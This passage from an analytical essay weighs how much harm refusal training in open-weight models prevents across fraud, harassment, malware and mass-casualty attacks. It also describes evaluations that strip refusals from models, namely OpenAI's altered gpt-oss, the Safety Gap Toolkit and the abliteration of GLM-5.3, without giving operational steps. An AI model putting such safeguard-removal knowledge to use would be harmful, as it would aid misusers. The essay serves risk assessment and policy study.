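Organised groups cause much of the financial loss from fraud. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment scams largely to criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour. These scams cost victims $7.2 billion in 2025, over a third of all reported losses. Such enterprises are determined misusers, and a refusal is only a minor obstacle to them.

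People whose complaints mentioned AI lost $893 million, 71% of it to investment fraud. The FBI believes many victims don't realise AI was involved, so the true total is probably higher. Its figures don't separate open-weight models from closed ones. Casual misusers can still commit small frauds, such as sending a false invoice, but they probably account for a small share of the losses.

**Harassment.** Casual misusers probably cause much more of this harm. A cruel message takes no technical skill, and the person may want to send it only while angry. Financial losses are a poor measure of the harm. Harassment and stalking accounted for about 2% of complaints to the FBI but only 0.1% of losses. *Developing a harm index for individual victims of cybercrime*, an Australian Institute of Criminology study, measures harm more broadly, using victims' own accounts of how cybercrime affected them.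 It found that 71% of the harm fell on victims who had lost no money in the most recent incident.

A few people can account for most harassment too. Buil-Gil and Saldaña-Taboada cite a study of Twitter accounts in which two users wrote 65% of the hateful messages. A model's refusal to help is unlikely to stop people that persistent.

**Malware.** Novices on crime forums have had little success in building malware with chatbots, so their share of the harm is probably small. The FBI recorded $32 million in ransomware losses, but that figure generally leaves out lost business and repair costs, and some victims report no amount. Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of cyber attack and found that AI did not consistently help low-level attackers more than high-level ones. Casual users' share of the harm could rise quickly if AI agents become able to carry out a whole attack from a typed request.

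**Sexual imagery.** Casual misusers make much of this material, but image generators run at home rarely produce written refusals, so *r* is close to zero for most of this harm.

**Mass-casualty attacks.** Most of the terrorism cases Zhang draws on involved more than ten days of planning, and an attack with a biological weapon would take far longer. Impulsive attackers, such as someone who picks up a knife in a rage, need little from a language model. A model could add harm mostly by helping with long, difficult plots, which only determined people pursue.

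The table below applies the formula to guesses about the casual share for each type of harm. It keeps the other inputs from the first example, although they would differ between types of harm too. It leaves out sexual imagery because those inputs don't fit image generators.

| Type of harm | Guess at casual misusers' share | Share of harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 40% to 80% | 5.0% to 9.7% |
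| Fraud | 5% to 20% | 0.9% to 2.6% |
| Malware | 1% to 10% | 0.4% to 1.5% |
| Mass-casualty attacks | 1% to 10% | 0.4% to 1.5% |

The figure for mass-casualty attacks is probably too high. It is based on the assumption that 12% of the harm from casual attackers is preventable, but a person capable of killing many people on impulse may not need the model's help.

### How developers assess severe harm

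OpenAI did not count refusals as a safeguard when it assessed the worst risks of its open-weight model gpt-oss. Before the release in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company trained a copy of the model until it refused almost no unsafe requests, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who knew a great deal about machine learning and could spend more than a million dollars on computing.

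One of their tests required long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused, while the altered copy scored above OpenAI's approximate baseline for human experts. Someone who tested only the released model could have concluded that it lacked useful information. In the hacking tests, the released model never refused, so there were no refusals to remove.

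On nearly all the tests, the altered copy did about as well as or worse than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, the altered copy matched or slightly outperformed the best open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available, but would not substantially advance them. This conclusion helped OpenAI decide to release the model.

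The comparison probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to its open-weight rivals, because the team did not alter those models in the same way. Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models, because small increases over a series of releases could add up to a dangerous level. Open-weight models have improved a great deal since August 2025, so the reassuring result is weak evidence about current ones.

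Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tested how the effect of removing refusals changes with model size, using Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. For each model, they multiplied the share of dangerous questions it answered by its score on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge. Their "safety gap" is the difference in this product between the original model and the version with refusals removed.

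The stock models typically answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous questions, while versions with their refusals removed answered up to 95%. Removing the refusals barely changed a model's knowledge. In the Llama family, scores on the biology test rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. If both answered 95% of dangerous questions once their refusals were removed, the combined measure (the share of questions answered multiplied by the test score) would be 0.52 for the smallest and 0.81 for the largest. For most stock versions, it stayed below 0.05 regardless of size.

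The growth in knowledge is larger than those scores indicate, because random guessing would get a quarter of the answers right. After a standard correction for guessing, the smallest model scored about 40% and the largest about 80%.

This measure is rough because the knowledge questions were themselves harmless, and choosing the right answer from four is much easier than guiding someone through a dangerous project. The pattern may also not hold in other model families. If it does hold, refusals on larger models withhold more from people who use the stock version, and removing those refusals exposes more to people who use a modified one. The formula's percentages would stay the same, but the amount of harm at stake would grow.

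OpenAI's approach is becoming the recommended one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, advises developers to judge a model by the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of it. It recommends an unrestricted release only if the risk would be acceptable even from "uncensored" versions, because one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards for everyone.

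Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has been cited as an example of a cautious release. Selected security partners evaluated the model first, then Z.ai widened access, and it published the weights last. This staged release gave Z.ai time to find problems before it lost control of the model. But it did not make the refusals any harder to remove, and Abliteration soon produced a version without them.

In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta or Alibaba had tested their models for dangerous uses with the safeguards removed, and DeepSeek had reported no safety tests for its R1 model. There is also no agreed method for such assessments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says a worst-case assessment must consider malicious alterations, but that it remains unclear how to estimate their effects rigorously.

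### Small percentages of common and rare harms

Supporters of refusal training can accept these small percentages and reply that a measure that takes little effort doesn't need to prevent much harm to be worthwhile. Suppose that 100,000 people a year would use open-weight models to harass someone, and that casual misusers cause 70% of the harm. By the formula, refusals would prevent 8.5% of the harm, equivalent to about 8,500 cases a year.

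The main drawback of refusal training is that models refuse some innocent requests by mistake. If that happened a million times a year, there would be about 120 mistaken refusals for each case of harassment prevented. That seems acceptable, since most of the people affected would lose only a minute or two rewording their request. Misusers can also reword theirs easily, which limits how much refusals can do to stop them.

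The argument is much weaker for rare catastrophes. If determined misusers would carry out one mass-casualty attack every ten years with the help of an open-weight model, a 0.3% reduction would prevent about one attack every 3,300 years.

Even a 0.3% reduction in risk is valuable when the harm is enormous. If an attack would kill 100,000 people, a 0.3% lower chance of it saves 300 lives on average, which would easily justify the cost of refusal training. But 99.7% of the risk would remain, so if the danger of a catastrophe makes a model unsafe to release without refusal training, the model is almost certainly still unsafe to release with it.
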